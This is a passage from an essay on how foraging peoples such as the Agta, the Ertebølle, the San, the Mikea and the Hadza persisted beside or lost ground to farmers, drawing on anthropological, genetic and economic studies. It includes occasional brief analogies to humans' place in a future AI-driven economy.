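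Later creditors sold other goods. Employees of the logging companies sold worn-out radios to Agta families at inflated prices. In the dry season, when food was short, dealers in rattan, a climbing palm used for furniture and binding, landed sacks of rice, sugar and coffee on the coast. They came back weeks later for the rattan that the Agta now owed them. Griffin observes that Agta families deliberately stretched their credit, because a farmer who was owed a large debt had an interest in feeding his debtors.

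A cheated Agta family could reach officials only through its *ibay*, who were supposed to help in legal and medical matters. Lowland farmers, even poor ones, could reach officials through relatives and allies, and the courts gave them some protection. Many of the later settlers did not want lasting partnerships of this kind, because they thought the world was changing too fast for the Agta to be a good investment. The Agta therefore lost protectors as their need for protection grew. In the 1980s, the army and communist insurgents both forced Agta men to serve with them, and several men whom Griffin knew died in an ambush.

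### How much did numbers matter?

The lowland population around Casiguran grew slowly for 250 years, then rapidly in the twentieth century. The table combines the lowland figures that Griffin cites with Headland's counts of the Casiguran Agta.

| Year | Casiguran Agta | Lowlanders in Casiguran |
|---|---|---|
| 1649 | – | 1,560 |
| About 1900 | – | 2,067 |
| 1936 | 1,000 | – |
| 1962 | 800 | 9,381 |
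| 1977 | 617 | – |
| 1980s | about 600 | about 35,000 |

There were about 12 lowlanders for every Agta in 1962 and almost 60 in the 1980s. According to Griffin, the Agta were generally more exploited and became more dependent where lowlanders were more numerous and lived closer to them.

However, the Agta population does not follow these figures closely. It fell by a fifth between 1936 and 1962, before the largest wave of settlers arrived and while most of the old forest was still standing. It fell by nearly a quarter in the next fifteen years, then levelled off while the lowland population was growing fastest. If each new settler had imposed the same net burden, the decline would have sped up.

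Disease explains more of the pattern. Between 1977 and 1983, Headland recorded 157 births and 166 deaths among the Casiguran Agta. Women who lived past 45 had borne more than seven children on average, but 46% of children died. The main causes of adult death included tuberculosis, pneumonia, alcoholism and homicide. Settlers probably made several of these worse by bringing infections and liquor and leaving the Agta with poorer food, but deaths did not simply rise with the number of settlers.

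A group that Griffin studied on the coast of Cagayan, farther north, became dependent within about three years, without any large farming population nearby. In 1980 these Agta grew rice, sweet potatoes and cassava, hunted and fished, and went weeks at a time without buying rice. They sometimes sold sweet potatoes to loggers. Then a logging company built a camp and a store in their territory. By the dry season of 1983 their fields had failed, and they were fishing day and night to supply the loggers in exchange for white rice, coffee and cigarettes. Trading took 40% of their working time, up from 4.5% in 1980–82. The later figure covers only the dry season, when they would have traded more anyway, but the change was much larger than the usual seasonal one. New access to alcohol caused trouble that ended only when the group's senior man died and the families scattered.

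The number of settlers did affect how they and the Agta treated each other. *Contemporary Relations between Agta and Their Farming Neighbours* (Minter 2009) traces the history of three Agta groups in and around a national park in Isabela, the province north of Casiguran. Only a few settler families came to Divisoria, a remote hamlet, from the mid-1960s on, partly because insurgents who trained in the nearby forest scared others away. The settlers gave the Agta seed and taught them to plough. Some Agta later sold their fields, usually on their own initiative before moving elsewhere, but the group farmed more land in the 2000s than it had in the 1940s.

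At Diangu, on the coast, the Agta kept most of their fields even though a logging company brought in many more settlers. An Agta woman who had married a settler was the first to build irrigated rice terraces, and her relatives followed about ten years later. One family returned from a stay elsewhere to find the village captain's crop on its land. The captain said the land had settled the family's debts and demanded 50,000 pesos for its return, far more than the family could raise. The family's granddaughter and her husband now work the land as tenants and keep two thirds of the harvest.

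Minter thinks that relations depended largely on how many newcomers arrived at once. A handful of pioneers needed the Agta for meat, fish and company, and got to know them well enough to understand why a family might leave its field for a season. The logging workers who came later arrived in large groups, had no such ties, and saw an unattended field as neglected land. On this account, the arrival of so many people harmed the Agta partly because newcomers who didn't need them replaced the pioneers who had.

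### What the Agta gained

Older Agta told Headland that they preferred their present life to the old one. By the early 2000s, casual work paid about $2.50 a day in cash, which bought almost three times as much as the unhusked rice they had earned for a day's work in the 1960s. They liked being able to work for new settlers instead of relying on their traditional partners. At least a fifth of Agta aged 15 to 30 could read both their own language and Tagalog, the national language.

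The Agta also valued the government hospital in Casiguran. Headland is convinced that Western medicine, which arrived in the 1960s and became popular in the 1980s, helped stop the fall in their population. The timing fits, although he bases this on long observation rather than a comparison with Agta who had no access to it. He also estimates that liquor supplied by the same society had made at least half of Agta adults chronic alcoholics.

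A population can become dependent while its income is rising. The Agta got better terms for their labour even as they lost their alternative to working for farmers. In 1962, a man who disliked a farmer's offer could go hunting, but by 1990 he could only look for another employer.

### Predictions of extinction

In 1984, Headland wrote that the Agta's biological survival was in danger. Ten years later, he and Griffin predicted that the Philippine rainforests would be gone by 2005, along with the Agta's culture. Minter (2010), in *The Agta of the Northern Sierra Madre*, places these forecasts in a tradition she calls the "tribal extinction paradigm". Dean Worcester, an American zoologist and colonial official, had declared in 1898 that the foraging peoples of the Philippines were rapidly disappearing.

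Minter counted 1,777 Agta in and around the park between 2002 and 2005, compared with the 1,644 another anthropologist had counted in much the same area in 1980. The non-Agta population had grown much faster, so the Agta had become a smaller share of the total. Only 4% of the Agta adults there whose marital status Minter knew had non-Agta spouses, while Headland found that 40% of Casiguran Agta women who married after the mid-1980s had married outsiders.

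Minter's broader objection is that earlier observers treated any change as loss. If the Agta stopped using bows or began to work for wages, observers concluded that their culture was dying. But the Agta's ancestors had already given up their original languages and changed their tools many times, and had remained a separate people. Minter thinks this flexibility is why they still exist. M. Griffin, another anthropologist who worked with them, concluded that changes he had first taken for a one-way decline were often part of a cycle. The same families moved between hunting, farming and wage work, and went in and out of debt.

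The criticism is sound about the Agta's survival as a separate people, but Minter's figures also show how poorly they were living. About 28% of Agta children in the park died before their fifth birthday, seven times the national rate. The Agta had also gained little control over their own affairs. They held seats on the park's management board, but more powerful members ignored their repeated requests to stop illegal logging. Even so, the Agta she studied were better placed than the Casiguran Agta, because fewer roads and settlers had reached them.

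*Mobility and Sedentarization among the Philippine Agta* (Minter 2017) puts the Agta population at about 10,000, a figure that appears to come from surveys Headland had compiled by 2003. About 3,000 live in Isabela and Cagayan, mostly in settlements of 30 to 100 people. They get most of their animal protein from fishing, and they barter fish, dive for lobsters for particular buyers, cut rattan and collect edible swiftlet nests for the Chinese market. Some also do seasonal farm work or take temporary jobs with logging and mining companies. Hunting now provides less of their food and income but remains important to their identity. By contrast, a group of fewer than 300 on the San Ildefonso Peninsula near Casiguran went from forest hunters to landless village labourers in under fifty years.

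### The Ertebølle foragers

The foragers of prehistoric northern Europe held out much longer. Farmers reached northern Germany and the Netherlands around 5500 BC and then almost stopped advancing. Archaeologists call the foragers north of them the Swifterbant people in the Low Countries and the Ertebølle people around the western Baltic. According to Rowley-Conwy's *Foragers and Farmers in Mesolithic/Neolithic Europe, 5500-3900 cal BC*, farming spread into their lands only around 4000 BC. By then the two ways of life had existed side by side for about 1,500 years.

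Foragers and farmers probably exchanged food. Researchers at the University of York found traces of dairy products in the pots of some hunter-gatherers from before farming reached the region. One of the researchers, Oliver Craig, suggested that the foragers got these products from farmers who lived perhaps less than 100 kilometres away. The traces are evidence of contact, but they do not show how much the foragers traded or whether they relied on trade.

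In *The long-term decline in terms of trade*, the economist Svizzero (2015) argues that trade eventually ended the foragers' way of life because the goods they sold bought less and less of what the farmers produced. Archaeologists had often attributed the change to rivalry among the foragers. In *Trade, immiserising growth and the long-term neolithisation process*, Svizzero applies the same idea to later Baltic seal hunters, whose main export was seal oil. In this account, the foragers entered the trade willingly and did not foresee that it would force most of them to give up foraging.

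Economists call it "immiserising growth" when an economy produces more and ends up poorer. Suppose a coastal people sell 100 jars of seal oil a year at two baskets of grain a jar, earning 200 baskets. They then hunt more seals and sell 150 jars, but the extra oil pushes the price down to 1.2 baskets a jar, so they earn only 180. Each family may still gain by selling one more jar, because one family hardly affects the price, but together they are worse off. If they have come to rely on grain, growing it themselves becomes more attractive as oil buys less of it.

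The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has Stone Age prices to check it against. Svizzero also infers from the long delay that farming did not spread north through migration. The delay shows only that farmers did not move north in large numbers for 1,500 years, and they could have done so afterwards. The York researchers describe farmers arriving from elsewhere and say that genetic studies so far suggest very little intermarriage. If so, most early farmers in the region were newcomers, not foragers driven to farm by poor terms of trade.

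The Agta offer a partial comparison. Their meat fetched a poor price, as Svizzero's account would suggest, but they lost their independence mainly because the game ran out and their neighbours kept them off the land. The Ertebølle foragers had rich coasts to fish, and for most of the 1,500 years the farmers stayed to the south. The foragers could therefore trade without living beside creditors and farmers who wanted their land.

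### The Kalahari debate

Both cases rest on the assumption that the foragers were independent before trade or settlers changed their lives. Since the 1980s, anthropologists have argued over whether this was true of the San, the foraging peoples of southern Africa, whom many had seen as living examples of an ancient way of life. In *Land Filled with Flies* (1989), Edwin Wilmsen argued that Bantu-speaking herders had reduced the San to clients without cattle of their own. He held that those who lived by hunting and gathering did so because they were poor, much like any other rural underclass.

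Stiles (2001), in *Hunter-Gatherer Studies*, notes that the revisionists Wilmsen and Robert Gordon treated even equality and sharing as products of subjugation. Thomas Gibson takes a similar view of the sharing ethic, which Richard Lee doubts. Lee had worked since the 1960s with the Ju/'hoansi, a San people around Dobe in Botswana. In 1990, he and Jacqueline Solway replied to the revisionists by arguing that contact with herders and traders need not lead to dependence.

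Part of the disagreement disappears when San groups and periods are considered separately. Stiles sorts foragers by their relations with farmers and herders, from no contact, through occasional exchange and regular partnerships, to near disappearance as a separate people. He places most of the Ju/'hoansi around Dobe and neighbouring Nyae Nyae at the stage of occasional exchange until the 1950s. They still had their language and territory. San groups in the central and eastern Kalahari were already in closer and more unequal relationships when anthropologists described them, and some San in Botswana and Namibia had reached the last stage. Wilmsen's account could therefore fit some San well but the Ju/'hoansi of Dobe badly.

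Groups can also become less dependent. Neighbouring herders long influenced the Aweer of Kenya, but by the time Stiles wrote, the herders had left and the Aweer had become less subordinate. Other peoples took up foraging after farming. Minter cites the Kubu of Sumatra and the Mlabri of Thailand, whose ancestors probably gave up farming under local pressures. The fact that a people forages therefore doesn't prove that it has always been independent.

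A group's poverty also doesn't prove that it has always been dependent. In 1990 the Casiguran Agta were landless labourers in debt to their neighbours, but Headland had seen them living from the forest less than thirty years earlier. An anthropologist who first met them in 1990 might have wrongly concluded that they had been an underclass for centuries.

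## Did foragers survive on land that others did not want or could not take?

The Ju/'hoansi kept their language and territory until at least the 1950s in a dry part of the Kalahari where crops often fail. Many anthropologists have argued that farmers took the land where farming was productive and foragers survived on what was left, mainly deserts, the far north and dense rainforest. If this explanation, called the marginal habitat hypothesis, is right, most of the foragers who lasted did so because they had a refuge.

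The hypothesis sounds almost too obvious to test, but two of the three direct tests have gone against it.

### Do foragers live on poorer land?

Claire Porter and Frank Marlowe published the first test in 2007. They used the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list of 186 societies that anthropologists chose to cover the world's regions while avoiding closely related societies. For the place where each society lived, they used satellite measurements of net primary productivity, which is the carbon that plants take up in a year minus what they use to stay alive. They counted a society as foragers if it got less than 10% of its food from crops and less than 10% from livestock.

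In *Do modern hunter-gatherers live in marginal habitats?*, Cunningham, Worthington and colleagues (2019) repeated the test and reported that plants added an average of 600 grams of carbon per square metre a year around the 36 foraging societies and 737 grams around the other 150. The gap was not statistically significant, and Porter and Marlowe rejected the hypothesis. But plant growth varies so much from place to place that 36 societies are too few to settle the matter. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads is consistent with anything from slightly more plant growth around the foragers to about 300 grams less, which would be 40% of the other societies' average.

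Porter and Marlowe attributed the gap mainly to foragers in the far north, where it is too cold to farm, in a passage quoted in *Living on edge* (2006), Very Remote Period Indeed's blog post about their paper. In warmer climates, the foragers' land was slightly more productive than the farmers'. Porter and Marlowe had good reason to look at warm places separately, because they wanted to know whether recent foragers resemble those who lived before farming. But the northern peoples are evidence that foragers lasted by living in refuges. Thirteen of the 36 foraging societies lived more than 50 degrees from the equator, where the sample had hardly any farmers.

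The definition of a forager also excludes the peoples who traded most. A people who got more than half of their food by trade counted as gardeners, however much they hunted. By Bailey and Aunger's measurements, the Efe and the Mbuti would therefore count among the farmers.

Cunningham and colleagues used fifteen years of satellite data instead of five, corrected the locations of 28 societies and measured plant growth within 15 and 120 kilometres of each. They also split the non-foraging societies into herders, intensive farmers with permanent fields, and horticulturalists, who grow crops in gardens or temporary clearings. Herders had the poorest land, and the foragers' land did not differ significantly from that of either group of farmers. But the comparison adjusted for rainfall and latitude, which can themselves make land unattractive to farmers, so the adjustment may have removed part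 of the difference.

They also acknowledge a second weakness, that few societies in the sample lived along rivers such as the Nile, the Ganges and the Yangtze, because larger and more industrial societies have long occupied that land. If farmers displaced foragers from the best land first, the sample leaves out many of the places where this happened. On the other hand, the Kalahari has probably led people to overestimate how poor forager land is. Even the most productive land around the !Kung (earlier anthropologists' name for the Ju/'hoansi and their relatives) had only about a third of the plant growth that the researchers' model predicts for foragers at that latitude.

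Low plant growth does not in itself keep farmers out. On land with plant growth below 1,000 grams, foragers had about a 75% chance of living at fewer than one person per square mile. For intensive farmers, that chance never rose above 25%, however unproductive the land. The maximum population density can therefore be much higher for farmers than for foragers, even on land that looks poor from a satellite.

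### What plant growth leaves out

Plant growth is also a bad guide to whether crops will grow in a place. Rainforest has some of the highest plant growth in the world, but much of it is wood and leaves. *Why did foraging, horticulture and pastoralism persist after the Neolithic transition?* (Medupe, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) reports that farms failed when the Indonesian government moved people from crowded islands to rainforest ones. Wild pigs, rodents, insects and weeds damaged the crops, and heavy rain waterlogged the soil.

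Medupe and colleagues compared rainfall and farming in 1,188 societies. They found permanent, intensively farmed fields mostly where rainfall was low or moderate. Only four societies had such fields in the wettest places, and all four lived in highlands, where water runs off. In Africa, intensive farming was rarer where conditions suited the tsetse fly, which infects cattle. It also appeared to be rarer in areas with malaria or elephants, but those results were statistically uncertain.

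In dry country, farming often depends on a river. The Pokomo of Kenya irrigate fields along the Tana, in semi-desert with little and irregular rain. People living a few days' walk from the river would have had similar wild vegetation but no way to farm. This may explain why Medupe and colleagues found no difference in plant growth between foragers' land and intensive farmers' land.

When Medupe and colleagues compared foragers with all food producers, though, they found, contrary to the earlier tests, that the foragers' land was clearly less productive, even after allowing for continent and language family. They had raised the cut-off, counting a society as foragers if it depended on agriculture for less than 16% of its living. As they describe it, this cut-off refers only to crops, so herders who grew very little may have counted as foragers. Since herders live on the poorest land of all,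 including them could account for much of the difference. Medupe and colleagues also remain sceptical of plant growth as a measure.

A better test is how well crops would have grown. *Cultural transmission and ecological opportunity jointly shaped global patterns of reliance on agriculture* analyzed 1,291 societies and found that how well the local environment suited the first species humans domesticated helped predict how much people relied on farming, even after controlling for more recent conditions and the spread of practices between societies. Foragers therefore seem to have lasted more often where crops grew poorly, although such places could be rich in other food. In Cunningham and colleagues' sample, only seven foraging societies lived at more than one person per square mile, and six of them depended on fishing.

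### The Rhine–Meuse wetlands

The lower Rhine and Meuse, in what are now the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany, had this combination of poor farmland and plentiful wild food. *Lasting Lower Rhine–Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (*Nature*, 2026) draws on the genomes of 112 people who lived in the region between 8500 and 1700 BC. Across most of Europe, farmers descended from people in western Anatolia replaced 70 to 100% of local ancestry between 6500 and 4000 BC. In the region's wetlands and along its rivers and coasts, a population with about 50% forager ancestry lasted some 3,000 years longer than in most of the continent.

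*Long-term hunter-gatherer continuity in the Rhine-Meuse region was disrupted by local formation of expansive Bell Beaker groups* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the setting. Around 5500 BC, farmers settled in the south on loess, a fertile soil of windblown dust. The land to the north consisted of peat bogs, river channels and coastal dunes. The Swifterbant people and their successors lived there on dunes and raised riverbanks. They relied mostly on hunting, fishing and gathering, but also grew some crops.

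Farmers joined these communities mainly as wives. Y chromosomes pass from father to son, and all 42 Neolithic men in the earlier version's sample had types common among the foragers who had lived there before. Mitochondrial DNA comes from the mother, and 50 of 71 people in the sample had types that farmers had probably brought.

A little intermarriage is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that in each generation one mother in fifteen came from a farming village, while every father was local. Forager ancestry would shrink by a thirtieth per generation and reach 51% after twenty generations, or about 500 years. By then, 75% of maternal lines would come from farmers, close to the 70% in the sample. If farmers' daughters had kept arriving at that rate for 2,000 years, forager ancestry would have fallen to 7%. But it stayed at roughly 40 to 50% for about 1,500 years, so later wives must mostly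 have come from communities with similar ancestry.

These forager communities in the Rhine–Meuse area stayed separate for a very long time, but they took in farmers' daughters and adopted as much farming as suited them. About half their ancestors were farmers. This complicates the York researchers' account of the wider region, in which farmers arrived from elsewhere and seldom married local people.

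The researchers suggest that the wetlands protected these people because the early farmers' methods did not work there. This explanation fits the geography, but they have not tested it against others. High forager ancestry also appears outside the wetlands, in caves far inland along both rivers. Olalde and colleagues think that people who lived along the waterways had closer ties with each other than with nearer neighbours on the loess. If so, social ties as well as soil conditions kept the two populations apart.

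This separation lasted through two changes that might have ended it. Around 3000 BC, people in the western Netherlands began to use a simple plough and to farm more intensively. They later adopted the pottery of the Corded Ware culture. Elsewhere in Europe, the spread of that culture brought many people with ancestry from the eastern steppe, but hardly any of that ancestry came to the western Netherlands with the pottery.

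This changed around 2500 BC, when large numbers of men and women descended from Corded Ware groups arrived. They mixed with the locals, and the resulting population, which used a new style of pottery called Bell Beaker, had only 13 to 18% local ancestry. Olalde and colleagues do not know what set off the migration. They mention that crop failures, epidemics and violence may have helped the newcomers, but they have no genomes from the roughly 300 years when the change took place. The plough may have made the wetlands more attractive to outsiders, but it had already been in use for about five centuries.

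Leiden University (2026) reports that the mixed population then spread to Britain and almost completely replaced the people already living there.

### Seven reasons to go on foraging

Winterhalder and Kennett (2020), in *Seven behavioral ecology reasons for persistence of foragers with cultivars*, argue that the refuge explanation undervalues foraging, because it implies that foragers' only advantage is a willingness to live where nobody else will. They point to California, where the land was far from marginal but people did not develop farming with domesticated crops. California is an awkward example, because most of its foragers had no farming neighbours to compete with. When settlers arrived in large numbers in the nineteenth century, they took most of the land within a few decades.

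Winterhalder and Kennett focus mainly on people who grew some crops but got most of their food from the wild. People lived this way for thousands of years in the Near East, Mexico and eastern North America. Under ideal conditions, 20 to 30 generations of selection are enough to domesticate wild wheat, so slow crop improvement can hardly explain why this way of life lasted so long.

One of their seven reasons is that people who move often, own little and share food would have to change a great deal to become full-time farmers. Another is that a crop that yields little adds some food without disturbing the rest of the economy. A third is that where people need both wild and farmed food, overhunting limits how large the population can grow, however much the fields produce. A fourth is that trade lets one people forage and another farm while both eat a mixed diet, as in the Ituri.

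The remaining three compete more directly with the refuge explanation, because they could keep people foraging on land that would support crops. The first is that foraging may bring in about as much food per hour of work as farming. The Fremont people, who lived around what is now Utah between about AD 600 and 1400, had maize, beans and squash but continued to hunt and gather. According to an analysis by Barlow that Winterhalder and Kennett cite, planting maize and leaving it until the harvest brought at best 1,300 to 1,700 kilocalories per hour of work. Gathering pine nuts and bulrush seeds brought 1,200 to 1,700. With returns so close, a dry summer or a good year for nuts could change which was better. Weeding or guarding a field made sense only if there was nothing better to gather that week.

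Farming also brought new risks. Foragers who run short can move, ask neighbours for food or eat plants they would normally ignore. Villagers who depend on a crop need other ways to get through a bad year, such as storing grain or scattering their fields, and early farmers had to learn these by trial and error. Skeletons from communities that had recently begun to rely on crops show poorer diets and more frequent, more severe food shortages.

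Finally, people value a harvest less than the same amount of food today, because it is months away and may fail. Kitanishi suggested something similar about the Baka, and the Mikea of Madagascar offer a more detailed example.

All seven reasons concern why foragers do not become farmers, but most do not explain why farmers do not take the foragers' land. In the model, these reasons reduce the rate at which people leave the foraging population, while a refuge reduces the number of places each farmer takes. Foragers who are satisfied with foraging can still lose their forest to neighbours who can feed ten times as many people on it.

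### The Mikea

The Mikea live in a dry forest in south-western Madagascar. They hunt small game, dig tubers and collect honey, and they also grow maize and manioc with little effort and sell goods at markets. The anthropologist Bram Tucker, whose work Winterhalder and Kennett summarise, studied how the Mikea choose between planting maize and digging tubers. After a few days of foraging, they have food in camp and start to plant. Planting gives them nothing to eat that day, so they get hungry, the harvest seems less worth waiting for, and they go back to digging tubers.

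Suppose, using invented numbers, that a day of planting will produce 6,000 kilocalories in five months, but a family expects to lose a third of that to drought and pests, leaving 4,000. A day of digging for food produces 2,000 kilocalories at once. When the family is well fed, it might value food in five months 60% as much as food today, so it counts the expected 4,000 as 2,400 and plants. When it is hungry, it might value the later food only 30% as much, so it counts the harvest as 1,200 and digs. The family therefore keeps doing both, even though planting yields twice as much on average.

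The Mikea's identity as foragers dates only from the seventeenth century, when they fled into the forest to escape the Andrevola kings' demands for tribute. They kept foraging to avoid slavery and political violence and, in the nineteenth century, French taxes and resettlement. Maize would grow in the forest, but it was a refuge because rulers had trouble controlling people there. The Mikea's neighbours consider them half-hearted farmers, a reputation that Winterhalder and Kennett say is probably useful when a government taxes crops.

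A refuge from rulers can also attract new people. According to *Ecological and cosmological coexistence thinking in a hypervariable environment*, Mikea have often told researchers that the name refers to a livelihood, not a kind of person, and that all the world's hunter-gatherers are Mikea. Some farmers on the savanna also call themselves Mikea. A population like this can last even if many of its children leave, as long as others come to the forest when they need it. The net rate of leaving in the model can then be negative.

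Minter cites the view that the Mlabri of Thailand also descend from farmers, and genetic evidence gives it some support. Foragers seldom share maternal lineages with neighboring farmers, but the Mlabri's only maternal lineage also occurs among farming peoples in the nearby hills. *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group* treats this as a sign that farmers founded the group, but acknowledges that the genetic data cannot rule out forager ancestors.

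### Refuge by rule

Land that outsiders could profit from stays a refuge only if somebody keeps them out. The most extreme cases are peoples who refuse all contact. The indigenous rights organisation Survival International's report *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) describes them as aware of the outside world and determined to avoid it. Some grow crops as well as forage. The organisation counts at least 196 such groups in ten countries, most of them in the Amazon, according to the Associated Press article *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025).

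Survival International estimates that logging threatens nearly 65% of uncontacted Indigenous groups, mining about 40% and agribusiness around 20%. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) puts the organisation's combined figure for logging, mining, oil and gas at 90%. These numbers are rough because people who hide from outsiders are hard to count, and because Survival International campaigns for the groups it counts and decides for itself what qualifies as a threat.

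In Brazil, the federal government is responsible for keeping outsiders off indigenous land. The constitution of 1988 recognises indigenous peoples' rights to the land they traditionally occupy. Since the late 1980s the government's indigenous agency, FUNAI, has generally avoided contacting isolated groups, because earlier contacts had repeatedly ended in epidemics. FUNAI can close an area to outsiders and keeps posts on some of the routes into it. This takes staff and police, and the state also gives up timber, minerals and farmland over a very large area. The work is also dangerous. In 2022, men involved in illegal fishing killed Bruno Pereira, who had led FUNAI's work on isolated peoples, and the journalist Dom Phillips near the Javari Valley reserve.

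The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that roads, miners and drug traffickers were closing in on isolated peoples where states offered little effective protection. In Peru, men of the isolated Mashco Piro people have appeared on a riverbank. Latin America Bureau's *Survival International report profit seeking threatens to wipe out the world's last uncontacted tribes* links such appearances to growing pressure on the forest.

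North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is much easier to protect. It covers only about 60 square kilometres, and the islanders shoot arrows at people who land. Indian law forbids outsiders to approach, mainly because the islanders probably have little immunity to common diseases, and the authorities patrol the surrounding sea. India pays for the patrols but gives up little else, since no industry depends on the island. Recent intruders have mostly been individuals. Islanders killed an American missionary in 2018 after he repeatedly tried to contact them, and in 2025 Indian police arrested another American who had gone ashore.

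The Hadza of Tanzania have never been isolated in this way. Marlowe (2005) wrote that they had mainly traded meat and honey for iron and tobacco, and that this had changed them surprisingly little in a century. But farmers and herders have taken much of their land. In 2011, the government gave Hadza communities in the Yaeda Valley a land title, and with it a legal basis for turning settlers away. The company Carbon Tanzania sells carbon credits for the woodland they leave standing and passes part of the income to the communities. Some of that money pays for local scouts who report clearing and poaching. Foreign buyers of credits therefore cover costs that the state or the Hadza would otherwise have to pay.

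Carbon credits of this kind pay for preventing clearing that would otherwise have happened, so land that nobody threatens earns nothing. Even on threatened land, the credits may bring in less than other uses would. Using invented figures, suppose standing trees earn $16 per hectare a year and a maize farmer would pay $30 in rent. The owners then give up $14 per hectare a year by keeping the trees. The Hadza might accept that loss because they need the woodland for hunting and honey, but a government with a claim to the land might not.

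In the Philippines, the Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997 lets communities obtain titles to their ancestral domains from a national commission. Title holders can regulate who settles on the land and refuse consent to mines and logging, so the state gives up some of its freedom to license those industries. The state does not have to evict earlier settlers, because the law upholds property rights that already existed. Residents must do much of the daily work of guarding a domain, which is a heavy burden for small Agta settlements. The Agta on their park's management board also found that a formal say does not guarantee enforcement.

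### What ends a refuge

Land that farmers cannot use may become useful once they have new tools. In parts of Africa where people foraged or kept gardens until recently, farmers now have permanent fields. Medupe and colleagues attribute the change to boreholes with motor pumps, chemical campaigns against the tsetse fly and electric fences that keep elephants out. Foragers had lived there partly because the land was too dry, too infested or too full of elephants for intensive farming, and they could not control how long it stayed that way. Humans likewise would not control how long an AI economy had no use for the land it left them.

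The new use of the land may be something other than farming, as when loggers cut the Agta's forest. Loggers' roads can then bring in farmers by making it cheaper to get crops to market. If a tonne of maize sells for $150 and costs $60 to carry out of a valley, a farmer whose other costs are $100 loses $10 and stays away. If a road cuts the transport cost to $20, the farmer makes $30.

Governments have ended refuges by reorganising land. The Wanniyalaeto, or Vedda, of Sri Lanka traded honey, wax and dried venison for rice, cloth and iron in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but today they make only limited use of the forest. *Historical Tropical Forest Reliance amongst the Wanniyalaeto (Vedda) of Sri Lanka* attributes this mainly to the reorganisation of land and the growth of the state, which began under British rule and continued after independence. Contact with farmers, which dates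 from at least the seventeenth century, had not had that effect.

A boundary that depends on a rule becomes harder to enforce as the land behind it becomes more valuable. Suppose an illegal logger earns $5,000 from a load of timber and pays a $20,000 fine if the police catch him. Logging is worth the risk unless his chance of getting caught is at least 25%. If the price of timber doubles, that threshold rises to 50%, so the government has to catch twice the share of loggers to keep the same forest closed. The government could also earn twice as much by opening the forest and selling the timber itself.

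## How far does the forager record carry over to humans and AI?

Anthropologists could live with the Efe, the Agta and the Ju/'hoansi because these peoples still existed in the twentieth century. Foragers whom farmers had already killed, scattered or absorbed left few records, and many left none. The best-known foragers are therefore the ones who lasted, and this survivorship bias makes coexistence look more common than it was.

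The bias also misleads people about causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that farmers surround 100 foraging peoples, 60 of which trade with them. Five hundred years later, 12 of the traders and 8 of the others remain. One in five survived in each group, so trade made no difference. But an anthropologist who visits the 20 survivors finds that most of them trade, and may conclude that trade kept them going. To discover the mistake, the anthropologist would have to know about the 80 peoples that disappeared.

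Contact may also have changed the survivors, since some anthropologists trace even the foragers' sharing of food to pressure from stronger neighbours. Lee (1992), in *Art, Science, or Politics?*, argues that historical and archaeological evidence can show how far neighbours shaped each people. Smith (1999), in *Encapsulation or Not?*, describes a search for such evidence at Cho/ana in northern Namibia, where Ju/'hoansi used to meet to exchange goods. The team dug up some 45,000 pieces of stone, but only 133 fragments of pottery in their second season. Elders told them that people had walked eight days to the Kavango River to trade with farmers. Smith concludes that the Ju/'hoansi away from the river wanted the farmers' goods but did not live under the farmers' control.

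### How many people have lived by foraging

*Man the Hunter*, a 1968 volume that Lee edited with Irven DeVore, contains the best-known estimates of the share of people who lived by foraging. It gives 100% of 10 million people in 10,000 BC, 1% of 350 million in AD 1500 and 0.001% of 3 billion around 1960.

Newer work mostly supports the first two figures. Lee and Daly, in *The Cambridge Encyclopedia of Hunters and Gatherers*, also write that virtually everyone foraged until 12,000 years ago, although the size of that population is uncertain. Macmillan's *Foraging for Food*, a textbook chapter, gives a rough estimate of only 5 million people about 10,000 years ago.

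Lee and Daly say that foragers occupied a third of the globe in 1500, including all of Australia and most of North America. They could still have been only 1% of the world's people, because they lived so far apart. The historian Adhikari (2014) writes in *We are Determined to Exterminate Them* that more than 250,000 Aboriginal people lived in Queensland before colonisation, or about one for every seven square kilometres. At that density, a third of the world's land would have held six or seven million foragers. That is between 1 and 2% of the world population in 1500, which historians now usually put at 400 to 500 million, though much forager land was colder and emptier than Queensland.

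The 1960 figure of 30,000 foragers worldwide depends on who counts as a forager. Namibia alone had about that many San in the 1970s, according to The African Mirror's *Namibia's forgotten genocide*. Most of them lived under settler farmers. The estimate can therefore include only people who still got nearly all their food from the wild. Lee and Daly count hundreds of thousands of people in forty countries whose families gave up foraging only a generation or two ago.

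A group's share can shrink without its numbers falling. Between the beginning of farming and 1500, foragers' share of the world's population fell by about 99%, but there may have been nearly as many foragers in 1500 as when farming began. Many forager peoples had disappeared from land that suited crops, but the share fell mainly because farmers multiplied. After 1500, the number of foragers collapsed from millions to tens of thousands. Humans could likewise come to supply a tiny part of the world's production without becoming fewer, but a collapse in their numbers like the foragers' after 1500 would be far worse.

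### The destruction of the Cape San

Dutch officials at the Cape of Good Hope kept records of the San whom their militias killed, so historians can follow this destruction more closely than most. When the Dutch East India Company founded a supply station at the Cape in 1652, about 30,000 San lived in what became the Cape Colony, according to *A total extinction confidently hoped for* (Adhikari, 2010). They lived in bands of ten to thirty people, mostly in dry or rugged country. Herders and farmers, who first reached the region about 2,000 years ago, held much of the better land.

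The company wanted fresh food for its ships, so from 1714 it rented out grazing farms of 6,000 acres (about 24 square kilometres) to Dutch-speaking stock farmers, known as trekboers, who spread into the interior. A San band in dry country might use 400 square kilometres, but the trekboers settled around the permanent springs and so controlled the grazing far beyond their farms. Even in 1795 there were no more than about 1,000 independent stock farmers, among 15,000 free colonists, yet they took the land of a people who had once outnumbered them.

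Livestock fouled the water and trampled the plants that the San ate. The trekboers shot game in huge numbers, partly to sell dried meat in Cape Town. Hungry San raided the herds, and many raids were also meant to drive the farmers out. In 1777 a San leader called Koerikei stood on a cliff, out of range of a militia's muskets, and shouted, "What are you doing in my territory?" He added that he would kill the farmers' herdsmen and chase them all away.

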